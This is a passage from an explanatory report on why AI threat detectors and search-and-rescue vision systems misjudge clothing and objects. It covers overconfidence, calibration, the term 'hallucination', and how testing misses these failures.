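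A small gap can still matter if the model rarely gives the unfavourable answer. A 2-point gap could mean 50% against 52%, but it could also mean 1% against 3%, in which case one group would be three times as likely to be called a threat. Khazaie and colleagues found that one model gave unfavourable answers to their healthcare questions for 0.1% of Asian faces and 0.9% of Black faces. They published no such ratios for the legal questions.

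The models' more consistent mistake was answering at all. A face doesn't show whether someone is a threat, so the right answer to nearly all of the legal questions was "cannot tell". On average the models gave the right answer 60% of the time, with GPT-5.2 at 86% and Llama 3.2 Vision at only 7%. The scoring also counts "no, this person is not a threat" as wrong, so Llama's score doesn't mean it called 93% of the people dangerous. None of the eight models is among today's leading ones.

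*How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports individual answers in which models linked turbans and Indian headscarves to jobs such as farmer and homemaker, and hijabs to caregiving. One model justified the label "Criminal" for an African man by wrongly calling his picture a mugshot. But another correctly identified a police officer from a red hat that was part of the uniform, so ignoring clothing altogether would remove useful information.

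In *VIGNETTE* (2025), three models were poor at identifying Sikh people, even those wearing turbans. This is a failure of recognition, and it doesn't show that the models were more likely to label Sikh people as threats.

*CompAgent* (2025) describes a system that checks whether images comply with content rules, and one of its sample outputs comes closer to a threat judgement. One tool scored the label "Hood" above 0.99 and both "Ninja" and "Person" at 0.56. Another tool reported a knife. The system then rated the image unsafe under "Criminal Planning", citing a black hooded jacket, a mask, a "suspicious posture" and the possible weapon, even though it said the object in the person's hand appeared to be a card or device.

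The output alone can't show whether the knife was real, but it does show how a system could count the same clothes twice. If the knife tool had learned to associate hoods with knives, the hood would have raised the knife score, and the final assessment would then have treated the hood and the knife as separate reasons for suspicion. Counting a clue twice turns odds of 3 to 1 in favour of "threat" into 9 to 1.

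To test the effect of clothing directly, researchers could photograph the same person holding the same phone while wearing a suit, a hooded top, a turban, a hijab and camouflage, and ask a model whether the person in each photo is armed. Repeating the test with people of different skin colours would show whether an outfit's effect depends on the wearer's skin colour. Neither Kolli and colleagues nor Khazaie and colleagues ran this comparison.

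### Empty clothes taken for people

A model may also detect a person where there are only clothes. The best measurements come from search and rescue, where a jacket on the forest floor can be a clue to a missing hiker. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that look for whatever a user names. They ran them on 4,400 forest images without people, all but 180 of which showed clothes, hats, shoes, gloves or bags that the researchers had placed there.

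They first told the detectors to find only a "person", and counted every box that scored above 0.25. They then repeated the test with a request that also named the five kinds of belongings. The table gives the results for the original detectors and for versions trained further on forest images.

| Detector | False "person" boxes | Share on belongings | False "person" boxes after naming belongings |
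|---|---|---|---|
| GroundingDINO, original | 3,977 | 74% | 1,467 |
| GroundingDINO, adapted | 5,172 | 79% | 301 |
| OmDet-Turbo, original | 3,686 | 63% | 2,642 |
| OmDet-Turbo, adapted | 3,790 | 72% | 1,375 |
| GLIP, original | 89,942 | 6% | 91,457 |
| GLIP, adapted | 27,913 | 18% | 3,172 |
| OWLv2, original | 0 | – | 0 |
| OWLv2, adapted | 216 | 75% | 216 |

For GroundingDINO, OmDet-Turbo and the adapted OWLv2, between 63% and 79% of the false person detections overlapped belongings. The original GLIP instead produced about 20 false person detections per image, mostly on bare background. The original OWLv2 produced no false person detections, but its scores may simply run lower, since a score of 0.25 doesn't have to mean the same thing in every model.

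The high shares partly reflect the choice of images. Belongings appeared in 96% of them, far more often than in an ordinary forest, so there were many chances to mistake one for a person. Kim and colleagues didn't break the errors down by type of object. Clothes made up more than half of the labelled belongings, but some of the objects mistaken for people were probably bags or shoes.

Naming the belongings cut the adapted GroundingDINO's false alarms 17-fold, probably because it gave the model more labels to choose from. If "person" is the only label, a coat that looks somewhat like a person can only add to the score for "person", but the model can use "clothes" if that label is available. Similarly, a model limited to gun, phone and bag has to divide an umbrella among those labels. The researchers consider this explanation consistent with their results but not proven. It can't account for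 the whole effect, because only 4,000 of the roughly 25,000 false detections of people that the adapted GLIP stopped making had been on belongings.

The detectors rarely missed a real person when the request also named a belonging. In a related test on images with people, they missed, on average, less than 1% of the people they had found with "person" alone.

*HitoMi-Cam* (Ono, 2025) provides similar evidence from a test with the opposite aim, finding people who need rescue. Ono, a Fujifilm researcher, laid clothes on the ground in unusual shapes and counted each one as a "person" that the system should find. The best of seven ordinary detectors reached an average precision of 54%, compared with 98% for the best detector in everyday scenes with real people. The detectors often labelled the clothes as a "dog" or a "kite".

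A 54% success rate is poor for a rescue but would be worryingly high for a security camera, because each success would be a detection of a person who isn't there. However, Ono counted boxes with confidence scores as low as 0.01, and a security system with a threshold of 0.7 would discard many of them.

The first step of Omnilert's process is to find a person, and the system could mistake a coat on a hook for one. That mistake alone wouldn't be a false threat detection. An infrared camera would help prevent it, because an empty coat is no warmer than the wall behind it.

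### People who blend in

Clothes can also make a real person harder to detect, because edges are weaker where the clothes and the background are similar in brightness or colour. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 255 and a jacket measures 60. The jacket differs by 120 from sand at 180, but by only 15 from jungle at 75. Neighbouring leaves in the jungle may differ by 40, in which case the strongest edges in that part of the image are between the leaves.

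This may partly explain why Maven did much worse in the Philippines than in Afghanistan, and why detectors rarely found a person in earth tones holding still beneath a drone. Neither result isolates the effect of clothing.

Recording more colours doesn't always help. Ono's own camera measures four narrow bands of light and classifies each pixel as clothing or background by how the material reflects them. Its average precision was 94% on the clothes laid on the ground but only 34% in everyday scenes, partly because it missed clothes that reflected light much as their background did. It also often boxed only part of a person or merged people who stood close together.

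The best evidence against a large effect of ordinary camouflage comes from research on clothing designed to defeat person detectors, because researchers compare that clothing with ordinary clothes. In indoor and outdoor physical tests by Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, ordinary camouflage had almost no effect on detection from any side.

Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) ran a larger physical test in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They filmed five volunteers from all sides with an ordinary and a thermal camera, at distances of 2 to 15 metres, and collected 5,220 pairs of images. The five detectors' miss rates ranged from 9% to 20% for people in ordinary clothes and from 9% to 22% for people in clothes with a random pattern. Both averaged about 14%, so a busy pattern alone evidently made no difference.

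In a simulation, Zhu and colleagues placed digital figures in street scenes. The detectors missed at most 0.4% of the figures in plain clothes, but one detector missed 15.6% of those in random patterns. Patterns didn't noticeably increase misses in real scenes, probably because those scenes contained so many other difficulties, such as poor light and people blocking each other.

Wang and colleagues also simulated random camouflage, and their detector missed figures wearing it 12.8% of the time. In a separate breakdown by viewing angle, it missed 24% of figures at 0 degrees, 14% at 45 degrees and 49% at 90 degrees. They didn't include a figure in plain clothes, so it is unclear how many of the misses were due to the camouflage and how many to a person's narrower outline from the side.

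Distance and background may explain why these results seem to conflict with the Ukrainian drone maker's estimate that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of its targets because they are camouflaged. The volunteers in the larger test were at most 15 metres away, while a drone may have to detect a soldier or vehicle hundreds of metres off. Soldiers also choose positions that match their camouflage and cover equipment with nets and branches. Green blotches do little to hide someone in a corridor, where there is no foliage. Ordinary camouflage therefore probably has little effect on a person detector at close range, but could matter much more at a distance and against a matching background.

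Both sets of physical tests measured how often detectors missed people, not how often they reported false threats. A detector could find every volunteer and still mistake a phone in a camouflaged man's hand for a gun.

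## Why is the model confident when it is wrong, and is this hallucination?

A confidence score measures how far an input lies on one side of the model's learned boundary between labels, not how closely it resembles the training images. An object unlike anything in those images can therefore get a higher "gun" score than a real pistol.

### Far from the boundary

Suppose a model sorts dark objects into phones and pistols by length alone. The phones in its training images are about 15 cm long and the pistols about 20 cm, so training puts the boundary halfway between them, at 17.5 cm. If the raw score for "pistol" exceeds the one for "phone" by the length minus 17.5, softmax gives

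confidence in "pistol" = 1 / (1 + exp(−(length − 17.5)))

| Object | Length | Confidence in "pistol" |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | 15 cm | 7.6% |
| Object on the boundary | 17.5 cm | 50% |
| Pistol | 20 cm | 92.4% |
| Hairbrush | 25 cm | 99.9% |
| Folded umbrella | 60 cm | almost exactly 100% |

The training images contained no hairbrushes or umbrellas, but the model still scores both higher than the pistol because they are further from the decision boundary.

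Real networks use many features and their boundaries bend, but something similar happens. Many are built from a simple function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its graph is made of two straight lines, and a network built from it is also made of straight pieces, though there may be an enormous number of them. Because that number is finite, an input that keeps moving in one direction eventually enters a last piece and stays there. From then on, every label's raw score changes at a constant rate. One label almost always gains on the others, so its lead grows without limit and softmax pushes its confidence towards 100%.

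Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, under a very weak condition, multiplying all the values of almost any input by a large enough number brings a ReLU network's confidence as close to 100% as one likes.

The theorem doesn't directly apply to photographs, because pixel brightness has a maximum, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained a network on small pictures of animals and vehicles, then showed it photographs of house numbers. Its confidence averaged 80% on the house numbers, compared with 95% on new pictures of animals and vehicles. A confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the animal and vehicle pictures would also have accepted 78% of the house numbers.

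Extra training on random noise cut the average confidence on house numbers to 26%, but it stayed at 76% on photographs of other everyday things, which look much more like the training pictures. A clarinet in a school corridor is probably closer to the everyday photographs, since most of the image is familiar and only the object is new. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) later proposed adding a class whose score is guaranteed to exceed the others far from the training data, but that wouldn't necessarily help with the clarinet either.

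High confidence on strange inputs isn't inevitable. Hein and colleagues also proved that an older design, which scores inputs by their distance from stored examples, gives every label nearly equal confidence when an input is far from all of those examples. And a detector that scores each label separately may give a strange object a "gun" score near zero. The score goes up or down depending on which side of the boundary the object falls.

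### 90% confident and 25% right

Even if the Kenwood alert scored 90%, as the students allege, one mistake doesn't show that the score was wrong. A 90% score is well calibrated if nine out of ten objects that receive it are guns, which still leaves one in ten that is something else, like the bag of crisps in this case. Checking calibration requires many detections where the correct answer is known.

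The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model gives 600 answers at 90% confidence, of which 540 are right, and 400 at 60% confidence, of which 200 are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0 in the first bin and 0.10 in the second, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04.

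The model in the 2021 Air Force test was 90% confident but right 25% of the time, a gap of |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65 between accuracy and confidence. If 90% is the average of many different scores, the expected calibration error (ECE) is at least 0.65, because splitting the answers into bins cannot reduce the total gap.

Published values are usually much lower, with some exceptions. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model with downloadable weights, on 2,000 questions about pictures. Its average confidence was 99.9% and its accuracy 55.6%, for an ECE of 0.443. Its confidence was at least 90% on every answer, so a threshold of 90% or lower would have let all the wrong answers through. The figure may partly reflect how the researchers computed confidence for very short answers, and the pattern reversed on a second set of images.

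Calibration also differs between detectors. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), a study of driving scenes, the ECE of the older detector Faster R-CNN rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain. YOLO detectors stayed well calibrated in all conditions, while DETR, which is built on the transformer design that language models use, had the largest calibration errors.

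A low ECE can be misleading. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 objects a score of 0.9. It is right on 855 of the 900 filmed from ordinary angles and 45 of the 100 filmed from an unusual one. Its overall accuracy is 90%, so its ECE is zero, even though it is right only 45% of the time from the unusual angle. A useless model can also have an ECE of zero. If 1% of clips show a gun, a model that gives every clip a 1% chance of showing one is perfectly calibrated but never raises an alert.

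### Why recalibration doesn't carry over

Developers can correct confidence scores after training. The most common method, temperature scaling, divides every raw score by the same number, T, before applying softmax. With the earlier raw scores of 4 for gun, 2 for phone and 1 for bag, a T of 2 lowers the confidence in "gun" from 84% to 63%. The prediction is still "gun", because dividing by T doesn't change the order of the scores.

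Developers choose T using labelled images they kept out of training, which usually come from the same collection. If the model is right 63% of the time when it reports 84% confidence, a T of 2 corrects this. Suppose that at a new site the model is right only 25% of the time when it produces the same raw scores. The corrected model still reports 63%, because T was fixed in advance and is not adjusted for the new site. A model already well calibrated on familiar images would get no correction.

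Ovadia, Nado and colleagues tested this on a large scale in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019). They rotated handwritten digits by increasing amounts and distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. Temperature scaling worked well on the original test images but less well the more the images were changed. On one photo collection, the recalibrated model's ECE was at most 0.022 for the best-calibrated quarter of the distorted sets and at least 0.180 for the worst quarter. Recalibration still helped, as the worst quarter's ECE was at least 0.288 without it. But the low calibration error on the original images did not predict the error on distorted ones.

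However, *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that three newer image classifiers were underconfident on familiar photographs. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, which temperature scaling cut to 0.016. When the researchers distorted the images, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the original underconfidence offset some of the shift towards overconfidence.

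Recalibration removes that margin. Suppose a model is 80% confident on both familiar images and images from new conditions, but is right 90% of the time on the first and 78% on the second. Raising its confidence to 90% fixes the familiar case but widens the gap between confidence and accuracy in the new one from 2 points to 12. Hekler and colleagues observed this effect in EVA, another of the newer models. At the two highest levels of distortion, temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 and 0.034.

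Their result on medical images is more worrying for threat detection. They retrained classifiers, including two of the newer designs, on 10,015 pictures of skin lesions, and the older pattern returned, with calibration getting worse as errors increased. They concluded that the newer models' resilience came mainly from earlier training on vast numbers of similar pictures. A gun detector adapted with about 10,000 images, like the one Dumitru and Spînu built, may have more in common with the skin classifiers, although nobody has run the same test on one.

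Methods that improved the calibration of confidence scores on unfamiliar data often worsened it on familiar data in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on real changes of place, population and equipment.

Better confidence scores don't restore lost accuracy. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* describes earlier research (2026) in which recalibration improved a detector's scores in fog, but the detector still located objects less accurately. It also notes that unfamiliar conditions hurt detectors mainly by making them miss objects, and a missed object has no score to correct. For the same reasons, a threshold that works at one site may be wrong for another.

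### What hallucination means for language models

People often call confident AI mistakes hallucinations. The word became widely known through language models, which can write a plausible reference to a book that doesn't exist. According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), researchers first used it for text that was unfaithful to a source document, such as a summary with an invented detail. They later extended it to factual errors and to answers that contradict their instructions or themselves. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of how different fields use the term, found no consistent definition.

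Many researchers dislike the word "hallucination". In one study of researchers' views, 40% preferred "fabrication". Others prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false accounts, without meaning to deceive. *Confabulation* (2024) explains that this term avoids implying that a language model has sensory experiences, and that it may be less stigmatising to people with mental illness. The objection about sensory experiences is somewhat weaker for camera systems because they process images, but a system can mislabel an image without experiencing anything.

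Vision-language models can describe objects that aren't in the picture, which researchers call object hallucination. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) found in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* that the invented objects are often ones that usually appear alongside the objects in the picture. In pictures containing a dining table, between 56% and 66% of the objects that four models invented were among the ten that most often appear with dining tables. Picking at random from the 80 kinds of object labelled in the image collection would have given about 13%. An association from the training data, such as the one between camouflage and guns, can add to or outweigh the visual evidence.

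### How often do models invent objects?

An early measure, CHAIR, compares the objects a model mentions in a caption with a list that people made of what is in the picture. The result depends heavily on how the request is worded. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA, an older model, for a "short caption", 33% of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked for a "brief description", it wrote longer captions and the figure rose to 63%.

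A yes-or-no test called POPE asks questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" Half the questions are about objects that are in the image, and half are about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most common objects in the image collection, or, in the hardest version, from the objects that most often appear with those in the picture. In the random version, one 2023 model answered yes to 96% of the questions and was right 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

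Models have improved so much that errors in the answer key now make up a large share of the remaining mistakes. *RePOPE* (2025) relabelled the images and found that this noticeably changed the ranking of models. *SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that answers some questions after a single look at the image and examines the rest more closely. The original labels marked 234 of its single-look answers as wrong. Under the corrected labels, 137 of these were right and another 41 were dropped as ambiguous, leaving 56 errors, an error rate of 2%. That rate covers only the single-look answers, and those questions were probably easier than average.

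CHAIR has a similar problem. In *CLOSE* (2026), the standard script counted 440 hallucinated objects in captions that the small model Qwen3-VL-8B wrote for 500 images. In 80 cases, the caption used "orange" as a colour and the script counted it as a fruit. After the researchers removed these and similar errors, 313 cases remained. These were checked against the images twice. The object was judged absent in both checks in only 58 cases, and in just one check in another 41. Most of the rest involved words with a second meaning, disputes over categories, or objects that were in the picture.

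Harder tests give much higher rates. In *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026), whose questions are about objects across several images, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 64.4% of the time and GPT-5 63.1%, while 29 models averaged 36.1%. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports overall hallucination rates of 27.7% for GPT-5.2 and 32.2% for Gemini 3 Pro, but its questions also test knowledge and the ability to follow instructions. Among eight smaller models in *HALP* (2026), the lowest rate of object-related hallucination was 5.8%.

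None of these tests covers today's leading models, and the rates aren't comparable because each test counts something different. The rates also can't be used to estimate how often a security camera will report a gun that isn't there. Half of POPE's questions are about absent objects, while a school camera might film for years without a gun in view.

### Does the word fit a detector?

The best argument for applying the word "hallucination" to detectors comes from *Hallucination In Object Detection* (2021). Kayhan, Vredebregt and van Gemert collected 10,000 photographs of bikes and labelled 22 parts in each, noting which were missing. Popular detectors sometimes detected a part that was missing and even drew the box exactly where it should have been. The rest of the bike was apparently enough context to trigger the detection, much as a dining table can lead a model to mention a chair that isn't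 there.

A model could report a pistol in an empty hand at hip height if most such hands in its training images held pistols. Calling this error a hallucination is useful because it warns people that the system can report an object with no support in the image. That gives them a reason to check the picture, even if the confidence score is 0.9.

Most of the documented errors, however, involve wrong labels on real objects, such as the crisps at Kenwood, the clarinet in Oviedo and the cloud that Maven labelled a school bus. Each object shared some visible features with what the software reported. The word "hallucination" suggests that the software made something up, which draws attention away from causes that developers could test and perhaps fix, such as pose, angle, lighting or training images.

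The word "hallucination" can also hide mistakes by people. At Kenwood, police responded to an alert that had been cancelled, which would have been a failure whatever had caused the alert.

Some military writers use "hallucination" so broadly that the term loses most of its meaning. *Effects of AI Hallucinations on Military Systems* (Frunzeti, Tomoiagă and Coșereanu, 2025) includes false negatives, such as failing to spot a camouflaged position, even though a system that misses something hasn't invented anything. Viveros Álvarez limits the term to outputs in which a system perceives patterns or objects that don't exist. She separately lists brittleness, meaning poor performance on data unlike any the system has encountered before. That distinction is more useful, although one event can involve both, since unfamiliar conditions may lead a detector to report something that isn't there.

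"Hallucination" fits best when a detector reports an object where there is none, such as a gun on a bare wall or a pedal on a bicycle that is missing one. A clarinet labelled as a rifle is better called a misclassification. The boundary is less clear for vision-language models. If one were shown an image of the boy in Oviedo and answered yes to "Is there a rifle in the image?", POPE would count a hallucination, because the test records only that the rifle is absent, not whether something else resembled it. *VL-Calibration* (2026) likewise counts both nonexistent and misperceived details as visual hallucination, which it names as the main source of confident wrong answers in its sample. A developer needs to know which error occurred, because more pictures of clarinets might prevent a misclassification but wouldn't necessarily stop a model from reporting guns in empty hands.

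A model that labels someone a threat because of posture or dress is making an unsupported inference about intent, and "hallucination" is a poor name for that. But if a vision-language model justified the label by describing a knife that wasn't in the picture, the knife would be a hallucination and the label would be an inference from it.

Overconfidence is separate from all of these. A detector can report a nonexistent gun with a score of 0.3, too low to trigger an alert, or misclassify a real object with a score of 0.95. Nobody published the wrong answers from the Air Force test. The program may have reported missiles on empty ground, mistaken trucks for missiles, or both. Simpson's phrase "confidently wrong" is therefore more accurate than "hallucinating".

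## How do these failures get through testing?

The target-recognition program in the Air Force's 2021 test did well at first, then did poorly with a different sensor and viewing angle. It would have passed if testing had stopped after the first round.

A test predicts how a detector will perform in use only if it includes enough images and they resemble what the camera will see. Tests can miss failures when developers take test images from the same recordings as the training images, report an average that hides poor results in rare conditions, run too few trials to catch a rare error, or stage the test under favourable conditions.

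### Testing on familiar footage

Developers normally test a detector on labelled images they kept out of training. With video, the way they divide the images matters. A drone that films a man on a path for ten seconds at 30 frames a second records 300 nearly identical pictures. If a developer shuffles them and sets aside a fifth for testing, almost every test picture will closely match one in the training set. The detector can then score well by recognising that man on that path, which won't help it find someone else on a hillside. Researchers call this problem leakage, and developers usually guard against it by keeping whole recordings or places out of training.

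Venkat and Anjali measured the size of this effect on HIT-UAV, a public collection of 2,898 infrared drone images with 12,312 labelled people. The images are numbered in 39 blocks, each with one altitude and one light condition, and the researchers treated each block as a separate recording. Every block had images in both the published training and test sets.

With its threshold set to allow one false alarm per ten images, one detector found 32.7% of the people in the published test set, but only 12.3% when tested on whole blocks kept out of training. It also raised more false alarms on the held-out blocks (0.18 per image, compared with 0.11 on the published test set), so the gap would probably have been wider at equal false-alarm rates.

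Both recall figures are low because the detector was tiny, with only 46,000 parameters, so that it could run on a drone's small computer. YOLO11n, a standard detector with 2.6 million parameters, detected 54.5% of the people in held-out blocks. The researchers didn't report its recall on the published test set, so it is unclear whether a stronger detector would lose as much recall.

Venkat and Anjali call the comparison exploratory. They had chosen one part of the detector's settings using images from blocks that later served as test blocks. This probably inflated the held-out result, since recall was 10.4% when they chose the settings properly. They also inferred the blocks from image numbers and had no flight logs to confirm them. The two tests differed in ways other than leakage, so near-duplicate images may not explain the whole drop.

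Venkat and Anjali also used a repackaged release of HERIDAL, a collection of aerial photographs from mountain search exercises. In that release, 66 of the 103 test images were byte-for-byte identical to training images. Some test locations looked new only because the training set listed the same places under different codes. The researchers make no claim about other releases.

Suppose a detector finds 95% of the people in images it has already seen and 50% in new ones. With one person per image, its score on those 103 images would be

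(66 × 95% + 37 × 50%) / 103 = 79%

A search team would get the 50%. Venkat and Anjali had already kept whole locations out of training, so the duplicates changed the results of their own tests by less than one point.

Dumitru and Spînu's weapon detector reached 94.3% precision on test images from the same collections as its training images. Even without duplicates, that result doesn't show how well the detector would work on an unfamiliar school's cameras.

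### A threshold set somewhere else

Testing a detector at locations kept out of training also shows whether its threshold works in a new place. Venkat and Anjali chose thresholds for YOLO11n at one location, aiming for an average of either 0.5 or 1 false detection per image. They then ran the detector with the same thresholds at 15 locations that weren't in its training data.

It produced 0.87 and 1.68 false detections per image, about 1.7 times the intended rates. In an earlier run with the same method, it produced 1.70 and 3.08, or 3.4 and 3.1 times the intended rates. The runs differed so much that anyone who had done only one could have badly misjudged the size of the problem.

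The researchers also tried having a second model recheck the detections. For each image, the drone would send the 16 highest-scoring patches to a computer on the ground, where the second model scored them again. At the lower of the two targets, recall rose from 44.9% to 53.7%, a gain of 8.8 points (95% interval 2.4 to 12.5). A copy of the second model trained on shuffled labels found only 6.6% of the people, so the gain came from what the second model had learned about people.

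The effect on false detections was less clear. They fell from 0.86 to 0.64 per image, but the interval for the change ran from a drop of 0.75 to a rise of 0.30, and they fell at only 6 of the 15 locations. A drone that checks two images a second would make about 77 false detections a minute at the lower rate, although many of them could be the same rock detected repeatedly.

The gain in recall also needs confirmation. About half of it came from one location, which had 1,312 of the 3,091 people, and the researchers planned this paired analysis only after the run.

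### What an average leaves out

A detector can score 94% overall and still fail on most near-vertical views if the test set contains few of them. An overall score can also hide failures at particular flying heights. In Venkat and Anjali's drone footage, one version of YOLO11n searched each frame in 24 separate tiles. It ranked a walking person among its top 16 detections in 91.7% of frames from 117 metres but only 3.8% of frames from 9 metres. Pooling all four heights gives about 63%, which is far from the rate at either of these heights.

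An average over walking people can also hide how often a detector misses someone who stays still. On a second day, the researchers filmed one person keeping still while lying in the open at 117 metres, sitting by a tree at 90 metres and half under the branches at 60 metres. When the person wore earth tones, the small detector ranked them among its top 16 in at most 1% of frames, and the best version of YOLO11n did so in at most 7.5%.

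When the person wore a bright vest, YOLO11n's figure reached 100% at 90 metres and 95% at 60 metres, although neither detector got above 33% at 117 metres. That suggests colour matters a great deal, but some groups had as few as five frames. Height, pose, cover and image resolution also changed from clip to clip, so the researchers couldn't say why the detectors missed the person in earth tones.

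A drone company could therefore get a nearly perfect result by demonstrating its detector on someone in a bright vest 60 metres below, even though the same detector might almost never find a lost hiker in a brown jacket.

### The search for Patricia Wu-Murad

A real search in Japan shows what can happen when a detector is used outside its benchmark. Patricia Wu-Murad, a 60-year-old hiker, went missing on a mountain trail in Nara on 10 April 2023. The police search ended after three days, and her family then hired private teams. Their drones recorded 98.9 gigabytes of photographs and video, according to *Improving Drone Imagery For Computer Vision/Machine Learning in Wilderness Search and Rescue* (2023).

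*Open Problems in Computer Vision for Wilderness SAR* (Manzini and Murphy, 2023) describes running a detector trained on the HERIDAL dataset over 18,759 images from the search. On HERIDAL's own test images, the detector's average precision was 91.5% under a scoring method designed for search and rescue, which was not statistically different from the best published result. Manzini and Murphy measured this after the search had ended.

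The detector marked possible people in 1,377 of the images, and an earlier, less-trained version marked 1,522. The team checked them all and sent four to the searchers. The models often labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people, and they routinely missed members of the search team. A separate program that looked for unusual colours produced 5,234 more images to check, but the team sent none of those to the searchers. Neither program gave a useful lead, and Wu-Murad was still missing when the study came out.

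The drones may never have filmed her, so the failure to find her doesn't prove that the detector missed her. The search-team members are better evidence of false negatives, although the study gives no rate. Dividing four by 1,377 doesn't give the detector's precision either, because some of the other images may have been correct detections of searchers, who were no use as leads.

Manzini and Murphy blame the training and test images for much of the gap. In the three main collections for this task, people often wear bright, clean clothes and stand on trails or in open areas, and some are holding drone controllers. But missing people are often covered in mud when found, and they tend to seek shelter. The study didn't vary these features one at a time, so it can't show which contributed most.

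The proportion of empty images probably mattered too. HERIDAL has about two people per image in the release that Venkat and Anjali cleaned up, whereas most images from the real search probably showed nobody. Having fewer people per image would have reduced precision even if the detector had otherwise worked equally well. Exact duplicates could also have inflated the benchmark score, but Venkat and Anjali found them in a repackaged release that Manzini and Murphy may not have used.

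Venkat and Anjali cite another disappointing result, from a study of images taken about 300 metres above a forest during a police search. Anomaly-detection programs had a precision below 3.5%, and a recent YOLO detector failed.

Tests of gun detectors can be staged favourably in the same way. If a vendor's employee walks down a bright corridor holding a pistol at chest height, the gun appears large and clear in the image. At Antioch High School, according to the company's accounts, the gunman was either too far from the cameras or out of view of the ones running the software.

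### How many trials are enough?

Even a realistic test can miss an error that happens rarely. Suppose a detector raises a false alert on a share p of harmless frames. If the frames are independent, the chance of seeing no false alerts in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test is the one for which that chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

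A tester who sees no false alerts in 300 frames can say with 95% confidence only that the false alert rate is below about 1%. At a rate of 1%, a system that checks one frame per second from a single camera would raise 864 false alerts a day.

Baltimore County's network is a useful example because the inspector general counted its cameras. If software checked each of the 9,500 cameras once a second, it would examine

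9,500 × 86,400 = 820.8 million frames a day

Ten false alerts a day, close to the figure the students' lawyer gives, would be about 1.2 per 100 million frames. To show that the rate is no higher, a tester would need about 246 million independent frames with no false alerts.

| Independent frames with no false alert | Highest plausible error rate | False alerts a day on 9,500 cameras |
|---|---|---|
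| 300 | 1% | 8.2 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 24,600 |
| 10 million | 0.00003% | 246 |
| 246 million | 0.0000012% | 10 |

A system that averaged ten false alerts a day would pass the last test only 5% of the time. A system would have a 90% chance of passing if it averaged about one false alert every three days.

A network of this size would record 246 million frames in just over seven hours, while a single camera would take almost eight years. Getting independent frames is harder, because a frame recorded one second after another adds almost no information. If a coat on a hook doesn't trigger an alert at 10:00:00, it almost certainly won't at 10:00:01, when nearly all the pixels are the same.

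Suppose a vendor tests its software on ten minutes of video in which 20 people walk past. At 30 frames a second, that is 18,000 frames. If they were independent, a clean result would put the false-alert rate below 0.017% of frames. But if each person's frames all succeed or fail together, the vendor has really run 20 trials, and as many as 14% of passers-by could still set off an alert. (The 3/n rule gives 15%, because it is slightly too cautious for small numbers.)

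Frames can be related over much longer periods too. All the frames from one day share the weather and the school calendar. Seven hours of footage from 9,500 cameras could cover a single quiet night, and even a month might not include a dress-up day like the one in Oviedo. Venkat and Anjali therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole locations or recording blocks instead of individual images.

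Recall is harder to test because real guns rarely appear on school cameras, so someone has to stage the trials. If a tester carries a replica past the cameras 20 times and the software detects it every time, the true miss rate could still be 14%. If those trials cover four ways of holding the gun, with five trials each, the miss rate for any one of the four could be as high as 45%.

### What schools can check

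Undark magazine found no peer-reviewed studies of commercial systems, so school districts can't look up these rates in an independent study. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University who has written about the limits of visual weapon detection, told the magazine that firearm-detection algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint. But he said "we don't know yet how successful or valid" they are in the real world.

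There is also little academic research on the underlying methods. For a 2024 review, researchers in Brazil went through about 10,500 papers on AI, security and weapon identification, according to Undark. They found 13 on computer vision in schools and other public places, and noted a lack of studies of specific educational settings.

A school district can count the false alerts that reach its staff, but it can't count the guns its cameras missed unless someone stages a test or there is a shooting. It also can't easily check whether the vendor's test and training images came from the same buildings. A vendor could truthfully report very high accuracy and still not know how its product will perform in a school it hasn't been tested in.

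### Testing in the American military

The US Air Force asked a committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, to examine how the service tests AI. The committee's report, *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), found no standard, repeatable process. Individual projects made up their own procedures, although most of those the committee reviewed followed sound commercial practice. Nobody below the Air Force's top leaders had the authority to change this across the service, and the Pentagon's central test office had not yet published formal guidance on testing AI.

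The committee considered it "a certainty" that deployed models would face conditions missing from their training data. It therefore recommended testing throughout a system's life, instead of clearing it once as the Air Force traditionally did with aircraft.

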